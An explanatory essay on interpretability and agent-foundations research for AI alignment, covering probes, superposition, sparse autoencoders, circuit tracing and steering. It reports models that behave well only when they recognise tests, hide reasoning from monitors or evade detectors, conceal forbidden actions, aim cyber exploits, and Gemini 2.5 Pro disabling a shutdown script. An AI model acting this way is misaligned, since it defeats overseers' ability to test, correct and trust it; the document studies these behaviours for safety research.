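# Interpretability and foundational theory as enabling research for AI alignment: what they can unlock and where the limits lie

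## How understanding AI systems is meant to help align them

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations its training did not cover. Developers do much of this work directly on the system, by training it on examples of good conduct, testing it before release and monitoring it afterwards. Enabling research aims to make that work more effective. One branch is interpretability, the study of what a trained model computes internally and why it behaves as it does. The other is foundational theory, the mostly mathematical study of what agents are and how learning produces them. Neither makes a system safe on its own, because even when researchers fully understand a dangerous model, someone still has to retrain it or keep it out of use.

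### What training produces

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text one piece at a time. Programmers write the code that runs the network, but they do not write the rules by which it picks an answer. Those rules lie in the weights, billions of adjustable numbers that set how strongly each part of the network influences the next. The weights start out random. The training program shows the network some text, compares its prediction of the next piece with the real one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times, and later stages of training reward the answers that human or automated graders prefer. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei quotes Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic, as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

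Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, but the activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input, vary with the input. The network computes them in a stack of layers, each of which takes activations from earlier layers and produces new ones. A neuron is a single unit within a layer. Anyone with the model's files can read all of these numbers, but it is hard to work out what they represent.

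Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example in which a researcher feeds many texts about cats to a network with three neurons and averages the activations. The average, say [0.8, 0, 0.35], defines a direction in three-dimensional space. The researcher can use it as a cat detector by multiplying it, entry by entry, with the activations for a new text and adding up the products. Activations of [0.7, 0.1, 0.3] score 0.56 + 0 + 0.105 = 0.665, while [0.1, 0.9, 0] scores only 0.08. Such a detector is a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect whether the model represents a particular feature. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the network represents internally, often as a direction among its activations.

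Features can activate one another. Amodei reports that when a user asks Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and the "Texas" and "capital" features together activate an "Austin" feature. A set of connected features or neurons that carries out a step like this is called a circuit. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that explains behaviour by identifying these parts and how they interact.

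### Why passing a test settles so little

Developers cannot test a model in every situation it will meet. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* makes this point and describes tests as stand-ins whose results may not carry over to unfamiliar conditions.

A model that passes every honesty test its developers can devise may be honest, or it may detect tests and answer honestly whenever an input looks like one, but dishonestly on some other inputs. If every input in the test set looks like a test, both kinds of model get the same scores, and more tests of the same kind will not distinguish them. Training on those inputs also rewards both equally, so the reward gives no reason for training to produce the honest model rather than the other.

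Their internal computations must differ, however, because T has to work out whether x is a test and let the result alter its answer. This difference is the basic argument for looking inside. But an honest model may also register that it is in a test, without any effect on what it says. Using a probe to find "this is a test" among the activations is therefore not enough to distinguish H from T. The inspector also has to show that the model's answer depends on that representation.

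Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is already a practical problem. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at noticing tests and then picked the most ethical action. When Anthropic's researchers edited the model's activations by subtracting a direction associated with recognising tests, the rate rose to roughly 8%. This is an imperfect measure of how the model behaves unobserved. The subtraction only partly removed the problem, which suggests the real rate could be higher, and Google DeepMind warns that behaviour seen after such an edit may be a side effect of the edit.

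Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look better. OpenAI studied models with a strong tendency to "metagame", which roughly means reasoning about the test instead of the task, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so tests keep some value for comparing models, even where nobody can predict whether the absolute scores will be too high or too low.

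A model's answers to questions about itself may be informative, but they are not reliable. Amodei compares this to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. A better source is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. Black-box methods use only inputs, outputs and this written reasoning, while white-box methods use the model's internals. How much white-box methods can add depends on how much the written reasoning leaves out. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system to translate activations into English sentences and used it to find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. Their training procedure does not directly reward faithful translations, so they checked these cases by independent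 methods.

The gap may be widening. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites an OpenAI finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Five uses of understanding

Researchers hope that a better understanding of models will provide five things, each of which would be useful in the case of the model that passes every honesty test.

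The most direct way that understanding AI systems can help align them is by letting researchers detect flaws. Using a white-box monitor, they might find, before release or during use, that a model answers truthfully only because it has recognised that it is being tested. Researchers check whether such methods work by trying them on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

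Suppose next that a deployed model tells a customer it has finished a job it never did. To explain the incident, its developers need to know whether the model misread the instruction or represented the failure correctly and concealed it, because the two call for different repairs. In one apparently sinister case reported by OpenAI, an agent switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages and it applied that instruction to monitoring notifications too. Lindsey says such investigations are needed more now because Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions that their instructions ruled out.

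A third use is to predict how training will generalise, meaning how it will affect the model's behaviour on inputs unlike those in the training data. If developers add ten thousand examples of honest answers, the model may become honest everywhere, or it may only get better at spotting that kind of example. They would like to know which before they pay for the training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, written after the company's own incidents of 2026, argues that lasting progress requires knowing how misalignment arises, as well as what happened in a given case.

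Understanding a model could also help developers check whether another safety method worked. If honesty training brings the measured rate of lying down to zero, it might have removed the tendency to lie, or it might have taught the model when to suppress it. A similar problem arises with "unlearning", training intended to make a model lose hazardous knowledge. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined publicly available models trained to unlearn cybersecurity material, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The models still did worse on the benchmark, so a developer who looked only at scores would have called those methods a success. Amodei describes the same use of interpretability through the example of a doctor who scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again.

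Finally, developers could design better training. If they knew which internal process separates T from H, they could choose data or rewards that favour H, or even build an interpretability tool into training and penalise whatever it flags. This is the most ambitious of the five and has its own risk, which is that a model trained against a detector may learn to evade it.

Interpretability researchers also have aims beyond these five. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by some thirty researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits, includes the goal of extracting scientific knowledge that models have learned and people have not. That would be valuable, though it has little to do with alignment.

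### Nanda's list of 2022

For some years, researchers shared the arguments for interpretability mostly in conversation. Neel Nanda (2022) collected them in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, which lists 19. A "theory of impact" here is an account of how research would reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI. Some entries match the five uses above, such as auditing a finished model for deception or intervening during training. Others are political. Regulators could write better rules if they had tools to audit models, and a convincing example of a deceptive model might persuade rival developers to slow down.

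Nanda asked a small discussion group to score the entries out of ten. "Force-multiplier on alignment research" came first. This is the idea that seeing why a model gives bad answers gives researchers richer data and so speeds up the rest of their work, which makes interpretability a form of enabling research. Auditing for deception came second, and the hope that rival developers would trust each other more if they could inspect each other's systems came last. Nanda called the scores off-the-cuff and asked readers not to take them seriously, so they show only what a few people found plausible in 2022.

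The disagreement Nanda found most interesting, which has held up better than the ranking, was over whether to use the tools during training or only to audit a trained model. He favoured auditing and doubted that the tools would keep working if used in training, where the pressure to score well would break them. He reasoned that a model that is only audited gets no feedback on how its thoughts are represented, so it cannot learn to disguise them. Similarly, if aliens could read his mind, he would not know how to hide a deceptive thought from them. Others in the group favoured using the tools during training. They argued that a model that knows about the audit might develop habits that lead to bad actions without any deceptive thought at the time, so the audit could find nothing. Using the tools during training might catch crude deceivers early, and sophisticated deceivers can only develop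 from crude ones.

Nanda later wrote that he had spent one to three hours on the list and that its main point, that interpretability could help in many ways, still held. He was less sure that researchers should think about theories of impact day to day, rather than doing good science and pursuing the easy gains. Segerie's *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* (2023) began as a critique of Nanda's list and later expanded.

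### This model, or any model

Interpretability researchers study what a particular existing model is doing, while theorists study what any agent or learner of a certain kind must do. Interpretability researchers can check their findings by experiment, but another round of training may make a finding out of date. Theoretical results can cover systems that nobody has built yet, provided those systems satisfy the assumptions.

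Both questions arise for the model that passes every honesty test. An interpretability researcher would look in its activations for the computation that separates T from H. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what agents, goals and beliefs are, and which of their properties persist as agents grow more capable. A researcher in that field would study agents in general rather than this particular model. They might consider every agent that has some goal and knows its developers will change that goal if they discover it, and ask under what conditions all such agents do best by behaving well in tests. A learning theorist would start from the fact that H and T fit the training data equally well, and ask which one training tends to reach and how that depends on the data and the size of the network.

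Researchers doing work of the second kind can rarely say when it will be useful. One reader, replying to *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, argued that this is normal for important science, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted how his discoveries would change the world. The argument matters more for theory than for interpretability, because theoretical results are further from any working system. But it is weak evidence, because it cites two successes and omits the curiosity-driven work that came to nothing.

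### Where researchers disagree

Five positions dominate the debate.

- Some researchers want to reverse-engineer networks completely. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) gave the aim as a full specification of a network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode, and Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026 from the interpretability company Goodfire, offers the working hypothesis that networks are far more readable than the field had believed.
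- Others hold that partial understanding is enough if researchers aim it at practical safety problems. Google DeepMind's team took this view in December 2025, and Anthropic's moved in the same direction a year later. They measure progress by proxy tasks, measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a safety goal on future ones.
- Researchers in agent foundations believe that alignment of very capable systems needs a mathematical theory of agents, because experiments on present models may not carry over.
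- A neighbouring group puts its hopes in a theory of how networks learn, which would connect training data to the behaviour that results.
- Sceptics expect that none of this will reliably inform decisions about safety, and would spend the effort elsewhere.

Spending on this work is modest by the AI industry's standards. A 2025 survey of safety research estimated that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people worked full time on reverse engineering.

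Five questions, on which there is now a good deal of evidence, separate these positions:

- Can people make sense of a network's parts at all, or do its neurons and features mix too many things together?
- Does looking inside a model beat simpler methods, such as reading its chain of thought or testing it more cleverly?
- If an inspection finds no deception, can anyone trust the result?
- Will theory reach real systems before those systems become dangerous, and what other work would researchers give up to pursue it?
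- When researchers do find something inside a model, does the developer train, release or withhold the model any differently?

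## The case for reverse engineering networks completely

The most ambitious interpretability researchers want to explain everything a network computes, mainly because a complete explanation would let developers search for dangerous mechanisms instead of waiting for dangerous behaviour to appear in tests. For example, to catch the model that answers honestly whenever it detects a test, testers have to find an input that it mistakes for real use. A researcher who understood every mechanism could check whether any of those that shape the model's answers depend on recognising a test. A partial explanation would not be enough, because it could leave out the dangerous mechanism.

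Amodei applies the same argument to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. At present, developers can discover a jailbreak only by finding a prompt that works. He writes that if they could see inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and determine what dangerous knowledge the model has.

### From Olah's hopes to a target for 2027

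*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, gives an early version of this view. Hubinger wrote it after long exchanges with Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, and warned that it was his own interpretation of what Olah believed. In this account, Olah hoped to do something like the reverse of what a compiler does when it turns readable code into machine instructions. He wanted to turn a network back into code that people could read. The result might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, but it would be faithful to the network. He thought this was possible because networks seemed to learn meaningful features, so people willing to inspect every neuron could eventually understand them all.

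Olah's first proposed use for such understanding was auditing models before release, so that developers could discard a model and start again if it had learned the wrong thing. His team measured progress with a game in which one researcher secretly alters an image classifier, perhaps so that it labels any picture of a dog and a cat together as a rifle. A second researcher has to work out the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the pictures the classifier gets wrong. Olah also hoped that engineers would design models deliberately instead of by trial and error, and that trainers could reward a model for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer itself. His most distant hope was "microscope AI", in which researchers would train a model only to predict data and then examine its internals to find what it had learned. People could then use that knowledge without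 building a system that acts in the world, though he thought microscope AI was unlikely to be able to compete with systems that do.

All of this depends on whether stronger models are harder to interpret. Olah guessed that models of middling ability are the confusing ones, because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. He expected concepts to become clearer as models improve, until somewhere around human level they become clear but alien. His evidence included the fact that InceptionV1, an image classifier, was easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet, but that comparison is weak evidence for a trend extending to human-level AI.

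Hubinger (2022) ranked the goals by difficulty in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*. He distinguished understanding a chosen part of a model from answering a question about the whole model, such as whether it contains a certain algorithm anywhere. He also asked how far researchers can follow the training process, and whether their tools still give correct answers after developers train a model to satisfy those tools. He calls a model deceptive if it behaves well because it understands that it is in training and is playing along. The numbers in the table refer to his eight levels.

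| What researchers can do | For chosen parts of a model | For the whole of a model that is not deceptive | For the whole of a model that is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the finished model | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Explain how training produced it | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Train against the tools and still trust them | 3 | 6 | 8 |

Level 7 appears twice because Hubinger suspected that researchers could detect a deceptive model only by watching it develop during training. Such a model could use a simple strategy, such as committing to behave well until something very strange happens, and would then have few deceptive thoughts to find.

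Hubinger saw no obstacle to the first level except scale, but he did not think it would do much for alignment directly, since deception could sit in the parts nobody had understood or in how the understood parts interact. It came first because a researcher who has never fully understood a single part can easily be fooled about the whole. He began to think alignment was within reach at the sixth level. Its tools cannot find deception, but they might rule out something that deception requires, such as planning far ahead. If deception can arise without that precursor, a deceptive model would pass. Hubinger acknowledged that levels 4 and 5 cover only models that are not deceptive, and that someone who has only those tools cannot tell whether a model is deceptive.

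In an April 2025 essay, Amodei gave the programme a deadline. He compared the aim to a highly accurate MRI scan that would probably detect a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Anthropic's stated goal was that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei would bet strongly on reaching a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, but he also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. By his own estimates, the scan could easily come too late, so he called for more researchers and for export controls that might provide another year or two. The 2027 goal is also weaker than Hubinger's upper levels, because a tool that detects most problems can miss the one that a model is trying to hide.

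Amodei departed from Olah's earlier hopes in wanting developers to treat interpretability like a hidden exam. He wanted them to be very hesitant to train production models on its results, because doing so would destroy its value as an independent check. Even consulting the results too often while adjusting the training would slowly leak information about the exam. Reaching Hubinger's harder levels would remove this restriction, but in 2022 he judged that there had been essentially no progress on tools that stay reliable when models are trained on their results.

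### How a network can store more features than it has neurons

Reverse engineering would be easiest if each neuron represented one feature. Early work on image classifiers found encouraging examples, such as a neuron Amodei describes that detected cars partly from the activity of wheel detectors below the car's body. In language models, however, his colleagues found that the vast majority of neurons responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. They explained this with superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes overcoming superposition as the foundation for the field's larger aims.

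Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the idea in very small networks that have to compress a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then recover the list. Suppose there are three features, A, B and C, and only two numbers to store them in. The network can give each feature a direction, with the three directions 120 degrees apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle:

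- A: (1, 0)
- B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- C: (−0.5, −0.87)

To store an input, the network multiplies each feature's value by its direction and adds the results. To read a feature back, it scores the two stored numbers against that feature's direction, as the cat detector scored a text, and replaces any negative score with zero, a step called ReLU. If x is the list of feature values and the columns of W are the directions, the recovered list is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where b is an adjustable offset, here zero.

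If A alone is active, with a value of 1, the network stores (1, 0). Reading A gives 1, and reading B or C gives −0.5, which the network sets to zero, so it recovers all three values correctly. If A and B are both active, the network stores (0.5, 0.87) and reads each of them back as 0.5, half its true value. If all three are active, they cancel out and the network recovers nothing.

The scheme therefore works well when features are rarely active together. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide on only about 0.03% of inputs. A network that reserved one number for A and the other for B could not represent C, and would be wrong on the 1% of inputs where C is active. However, the scheme makes single neurons hard to interpret. The first stored number is −0.5 when either B or C is active, so a researcher who looks only at that number cannot tell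 which one it is.

Elhage and colleagues found that networks trained on frequently active features kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks overlapped them, often arranging them in regular shapes such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Networks without the step that sets negative numbers to zero never overlapped features. The researchers said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, but they proposed that a real network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. If that is right, the larger network is a definite object for reverse engineers to recover.

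### Separating the features

The usual tool for recovering it is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It has two parts. An encoder takes the activations a and calculates a strength for every feature in the dictionary, f = ReLU(W₁a + b₁). A decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds them up to give a reconstruction, â = W₂f + b₂. Training adjusts both parts to reduce

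loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the active features, weighted by λ. In the simple version, each decoder direction has length one, because otherwise training could make the penalty negligible by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

Suppose an SAE with λ = 0.2 has learned the three directions of the triangle and receives the activations (1, 0.1). An encoder that uses the same directions gives A a strength of 1 and turns the negative scores for B and C into zeros, so the decoder returns (1, 0). The squared error is 0.1² = 0.01 and the penalty is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, for a loss of 0.21. The SAE could reconstruct the activations exactly by combining A at a strength of about 1.06 with B at about 0.12, but the penalty, and therefore the loss, would be about 0.235. Training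 therefore favours the simpler description and leaves out the remaining 0.1, which may be noise or a weak feature that matters. The penalty also makes the SAE understate how active A is. Lowering A's strength from 1 to 0.9 doubles the squared error to 0.02 but cuts the penalty to 0.18, so the loss falls to 0.20.

In a real SAE, training has to find the directions from a vast number of activations. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, including one for hesitating, literally or figuratively, and one for genres of music that express discontent. There were far too many to label by hand, so the company used an AI system to describe them. When its researchers increased the strength of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is better evidence than a label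 alone, because it shows that the direction affects what the model writes.

Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, 30 million concepts are at most about 3% of the total, and a search for dangerous mechanisms would need a complete inventory. Sparse autoencoders also fail to reconstruct part of a model's activations.

### Tracing how features produce an answer

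An inventory of features would still not explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. Each layer of a language model typically has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each word. An SAE describes activations at one point without showing how the MLP computed them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the MLPs' output from their input using a few active features. They replaced all the MLPs with transcoder features to build a "replacement model" made largely of parts that people can interpret.

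The replacement is an imperfect copy of the original model. The largest replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so easy cases did not inflate the figure.

To explain one answer, they first run the original model on the prompt and record the error in each transcoder's prediction. They add these errors back in and fix the attention patterns at their recorded values, so that the replacement model produces exactly the same answer as the original. They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature by multiplying its activation by the weight that connects the two. These contributions are the arrows of an "attribution graph" that leads from the words of the prompt to the answer. Even a short prompt can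 produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the features with little influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Finally, people label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

The team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, adds 36 and 59. The graph has one path for the sum's rough size and another for its last digit. In the first, features for numbers near 30 and near 59 feed a feature for sums of about 92. In the second, features for a final 6 and a final 9 feed a feature for that pair of digits, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the two paths yield 95.

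The researchers checked this by intervening in the original model. When they reversed the activations of the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, as expected if it kept the rough size and added 9 to 9 in the last place. Doing the same to the final 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. Reversing the features for rough size did not affect the last-digit path. The two-path account therefore fits these results well but does not predict every answer.

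In the graphs, one feature's influence on another correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. But when the researchers disturbed the original model and the corrected replacement model in the same way, the results diverged further with every layer. The replacement may therefore reach the same answer as the original by a different mechanism.

The graphs also hold the attention patterns fixed, so they can show what information moved between words but not why the model moved it. The researchers asked the 18-layer model to complete an acronym for the fictional National Digital Analytics Group, with the N already in the prompt. It answered "DAG", but the word "National" had almost no role in the graph, probably because its influence ran through attention. A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen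 and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns as well.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied circuit tracing to a range of behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Seven Mental's summary of the paper, the graphs gave satisfying insight on about 25% of prompts. That is an impressive rate for a then-new method applied to a commercial model. It is much less reassuring to someone looking for hidden deception, who has no reason to expect the deceptive computation to occur on the prompts that the method explains.

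Each graph also covers a single prompt. To search a whole model, researchers would need to know how its features interact on any input. Ameisen and colleagues found this difficult because millions of features share the same space, and many pairs have strong connections but are never active together, so those connections have no effect. The team got a clear general picture of two-digit addition by keeping only the features active on at least 10 of 10,000 sums. It is harder to see how anyone would compile such a list of inputs for deception.

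### Training networks to be readable

Developers could train a network that is less tangled from the start, instead of untangling a finished one. OpenAI's work on sparse circuits, from November 2025, does this by training language models in which most of the connection weights are zero, so each neuron interacts with only a few others. Leo Gao, a member of the team, describes the results in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), an essay he says gives only his personal opinion.

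Gao compares the sparse models' circuits with one from a well-known 2022 study, in which researchers traced how a small language model completes a sentence with the right one of two names. That circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, and the researchers did not try to explain the MLPs. In the sparse models, Gao's team explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the whole circuit in a day.

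Gao's team also used a somewhat stricter test of whether a circuit is sufficient. In such tests, researchers replace everything outside the circuit with average values and check whether the behaviour remains. The 2022 study averaged over sentences of the same kind as the task, and such averages can carry useful information, for instance that a name comes next. Gao's team averaged over the model's entire training data, so the circuit had to produce more of the behaviour itself.

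The main drawback is that developers have to train sparse models from scratch, and Gao says the method itself cannot scale to the most capable systems. Explaining a sparse model also does not explain the model that people actually use. Gao thinks his team could extend the techniques to existing models, perhaps by tying a sparse model to an ordinary one on a narrow range of inputs, but that is a guess. Even within a sparse model, neurons picked at random are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits his team isolated. He hopes first for a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, which would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. Hubinger had set this approach aside in 2022. He considered it worth doing but did not expect it to provide all the transparency that alignment would need.

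Gao regards the field's measures of success as one of its strengths because they let researchers tell whether they are improving. He also reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures so far. He concludes that there is plenty of room for progress and that the field should reward rigour more. The scores also mean that nobody has yet completely explained even a simple behaviour by those standards.

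### Does safety need this much understanding?

Many researchers would rather apply partial understanding to practical problems now than try to reverse engineer networks completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted this approach in December 2025.

The first of Gao's two replies is that partial evidence can mislead. He compares relying on it to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives the programmer a sketchy and sometimes false picture. A debugger that shows the program's whole state often reveals at once that several assumptions were wrong. This matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model is honest in tests but may not be honest elsewhere.

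He also replies that only general understanding will carry over to models nobody has built yet. The most capable future systems will probably differ greatly from today's. Trial and error can show a developer that a training method works, but not when it will stop working. Knowing why it works would give the developer a better chance of foreseeing which changes will break it.

Some evidence suggests that mechanisms recur from one model to another. Hubinger cites research by Olsson and colleagues on induction heads, which are attention heads that predict B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. These form at a recognisable point in the training of essentially all language models of the current type. Ameisen and colleagues found the same structure for addition in their 18-layer model and in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But copying and adding are simple skills with few good solutions. We do not know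 whether deception also takes a recurring form, and a future system with a different architecture might not share even the simple mechanisms.

A reader commenting on Gao's essay gave another argument for the ambitious approach. Practical methods usually find a warning signal and suppress it, which gives the model an incentive to hide the signal. Researchers who understood the cause of the problem could fix it directly, and their understanding might be harder for a model to evade. The reader wanted both kinds of work to continue, and considered a line of research promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

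Another commenter doubted that the goal makes sense, because a capable model absorbs much of the world's detail and no person can hold all of that in mind. Looking up the relevant mechanisms for each question would not be enough either, because a hidden structure elsewhere in the network could make the answer wrong. A mathematician similarly suggested that researchers might find explanations that each hold for a small region of inputs but none that holds for all of them. Real networks also pose practical difficulties such as self-repair, where other components compensate for one that a researcher removes, which can make an important component look unimportant.

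Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible and defends pursuing it as a large bet that could bring large benefits. The first of these critics liked most of the projects involved and agreed that many of them are more likely than practical methods to remain useful for very different future systems. But he saw no clear reason to keep calling the aim ambitious if researchers settle for answers that are only much more robust than today's.

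## The case for partial understanding aimed at practical safety tasks

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team used to share the goal of reverse engineering networks completely. On 1 December 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads the team, and seven colleagues announced that this was no longer their main goal. They now pick a safety problem, find a way to measure progress on it with today's models, and use whatever method works, even if it reveals little about how the network computes its answers. They argue that researchers can do a lot for safety with a very incomplete understanding of a model.

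### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

Some months earlier, in July 2025, Nanda told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he no longer saw a way to reliably understand what AI systems are thinking before competition pushes companies to deploy systems at or above human level. He had moved from expecting a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to expecting a "high chance of medium big deal". He thought a method that finds deception with moderate reliability would still be very useful as one of several overlapping safeguards.

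The Google DeepMind team changed course partly out of disappointment. It reports that SAEs still reconstruct activations with significant errors, and that networks designed to be readable show no sign of becoming efficient enough for the most capable systems. Newer models have also made interpretation harder. They write long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so a single pass through the network is only a small part of what leads to an action.

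The team suspects that a network has some legible structure that accounts for the main features of its behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect its performance. It thinks researchers have succeeded in understanding the legible part but have made little progress on the rest. Its approach therefore depends on dangerous behaviour showing up in the legible part. That is plausible for deception that takes careful planning, but nobody has shown that it must be true.

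The team also saw new opportunities to test methods on early versions of the problems they worry about. Researchers had discussed evaluation awareness for years, but before 2025 they had observed only minor cases, such as a model remarking that someone had planted an odd sentence in a long document. They can now study it in commercial models or train it into model organisms.

This approach is attractive under two assumptions. The first is about timing. The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and it considers artificial general intelligence (AGI) likely enough within two to five years to favour work that would help by then. The second is that the first dangerous systems will resemble today's language models. People who expect a very different design have less reason to study current models, though the team replies that much existing interpretability research would not apply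 to such a design either.

The team cannot rule out that ambitious reverse engineering would succeed with more time, and wants it to continue as one bet among several. But it thinks an additional researcher would probably do more good by working on safety tasks. More controversially, it wants to judge reverse engineering by what it lets people do instead of by how accurately it reconstructs a network. Gao, by contrast, counts the ambitious programme's own technical measures among its strengths.

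### Stepping-stone goals and proxy tasks

A project of this kind starts from what the team calls a North Star, an intermediate goal that would help make AGI safe. Researchers measure progress with a proxy task, which the team considers good if success on it would make them believe they had moved closer to the goal.

| Goal for future models | Proxy task on current models | How the proxy task could mislead |
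|---|---|---|
| Stop models acting differently when tested | Suppress a behaviour that depends on recognising a test | The intervention may itself cause the behaviour that appears afterwards |
| Identify hidden goals | Train a model organism with a known goal and ask researchers who do not know it to find it | The training data may contain obvious clues |
| Detect deception | Detect lies that arise naturally, such as a model denying that it faked test results | A detector may learn to catch only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" |

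In one completed project, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang studied misleading cues in training data. For example, a capable model may notice hints that it is in training, and developers cannot always remove them. Their proxy task used data in which every example contained a misleading cue, and they tried to stop the model from learning that cue without changing the data. After several methods failed, they removed the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training. This could prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely.

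The team advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the chain of thought, and to develop complicated ones only when those fail. It followed this advice when it investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was solving maths problems on a computer and learned that the machine would shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown.

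The chain of thought suggested that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. In some runs, it reasoned that the problems were so easy that the script might be the real task. When the researchers wrote in the prompt that allowing shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, the model always complied. Nanda told Wiblin that it complied even when they said they would delete it and replace it with a better model. This is good evidence against a drive for self-preservation, since the threat of deletion should then have increased resistance. The team stopped there, without examining any activations. Palisade, another research group, later found that some Codex models, which specialise in programming, still occasionally resisted after the same clarification, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

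Researchers can also start from curiosity, but the team advises them to set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that tests whether their findings are real and useful. If they cannot find one, they may extend the limit once before moving on. The team accepts that some work, such as designing new network architectures, needs longer, and its members disagree about how much undirected research the field should support.

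### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example is the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested, using a steering vector, which is a direction added to or subtracted from activations to change behaviour. This raised measured misalignment from 0% to roughly 8%.

To make one, researchers write two sets of prompts that differ in a single respect. Set P might tell the model that it is in a test, and set Q that it is talking to a real user. They run the model on both sets, record the activations a at a chosen layer, and subtract one average from the other:

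v = mean of a over P − mean of a over Q

While the model is working on a new input, they then change its activations at that layer to

a′ = a + αv

The number α sets the strength of the intervention. A positive α pushes the model towards treating the input as a test, and a negative α pushes it away from doing so. All later layers work from the changed activations.

Suppose a layer has only three activations, which average (0.9, 0.3, 0.4) on the test prompts and (0.1, 0.3, 0.2) on the others. The steering vector is then (0.8, 0, 0.2). With α = −0.5, activations of (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) become (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). The method is quick because the researchers do not need to know what any of the three numbers represents, but not knowing also makes side effects easy to miss. If the test prompts sounded more like fiction than the others, and the third number tracked fiction, the intervention would also change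 how strongly the model represented the input as fiction.

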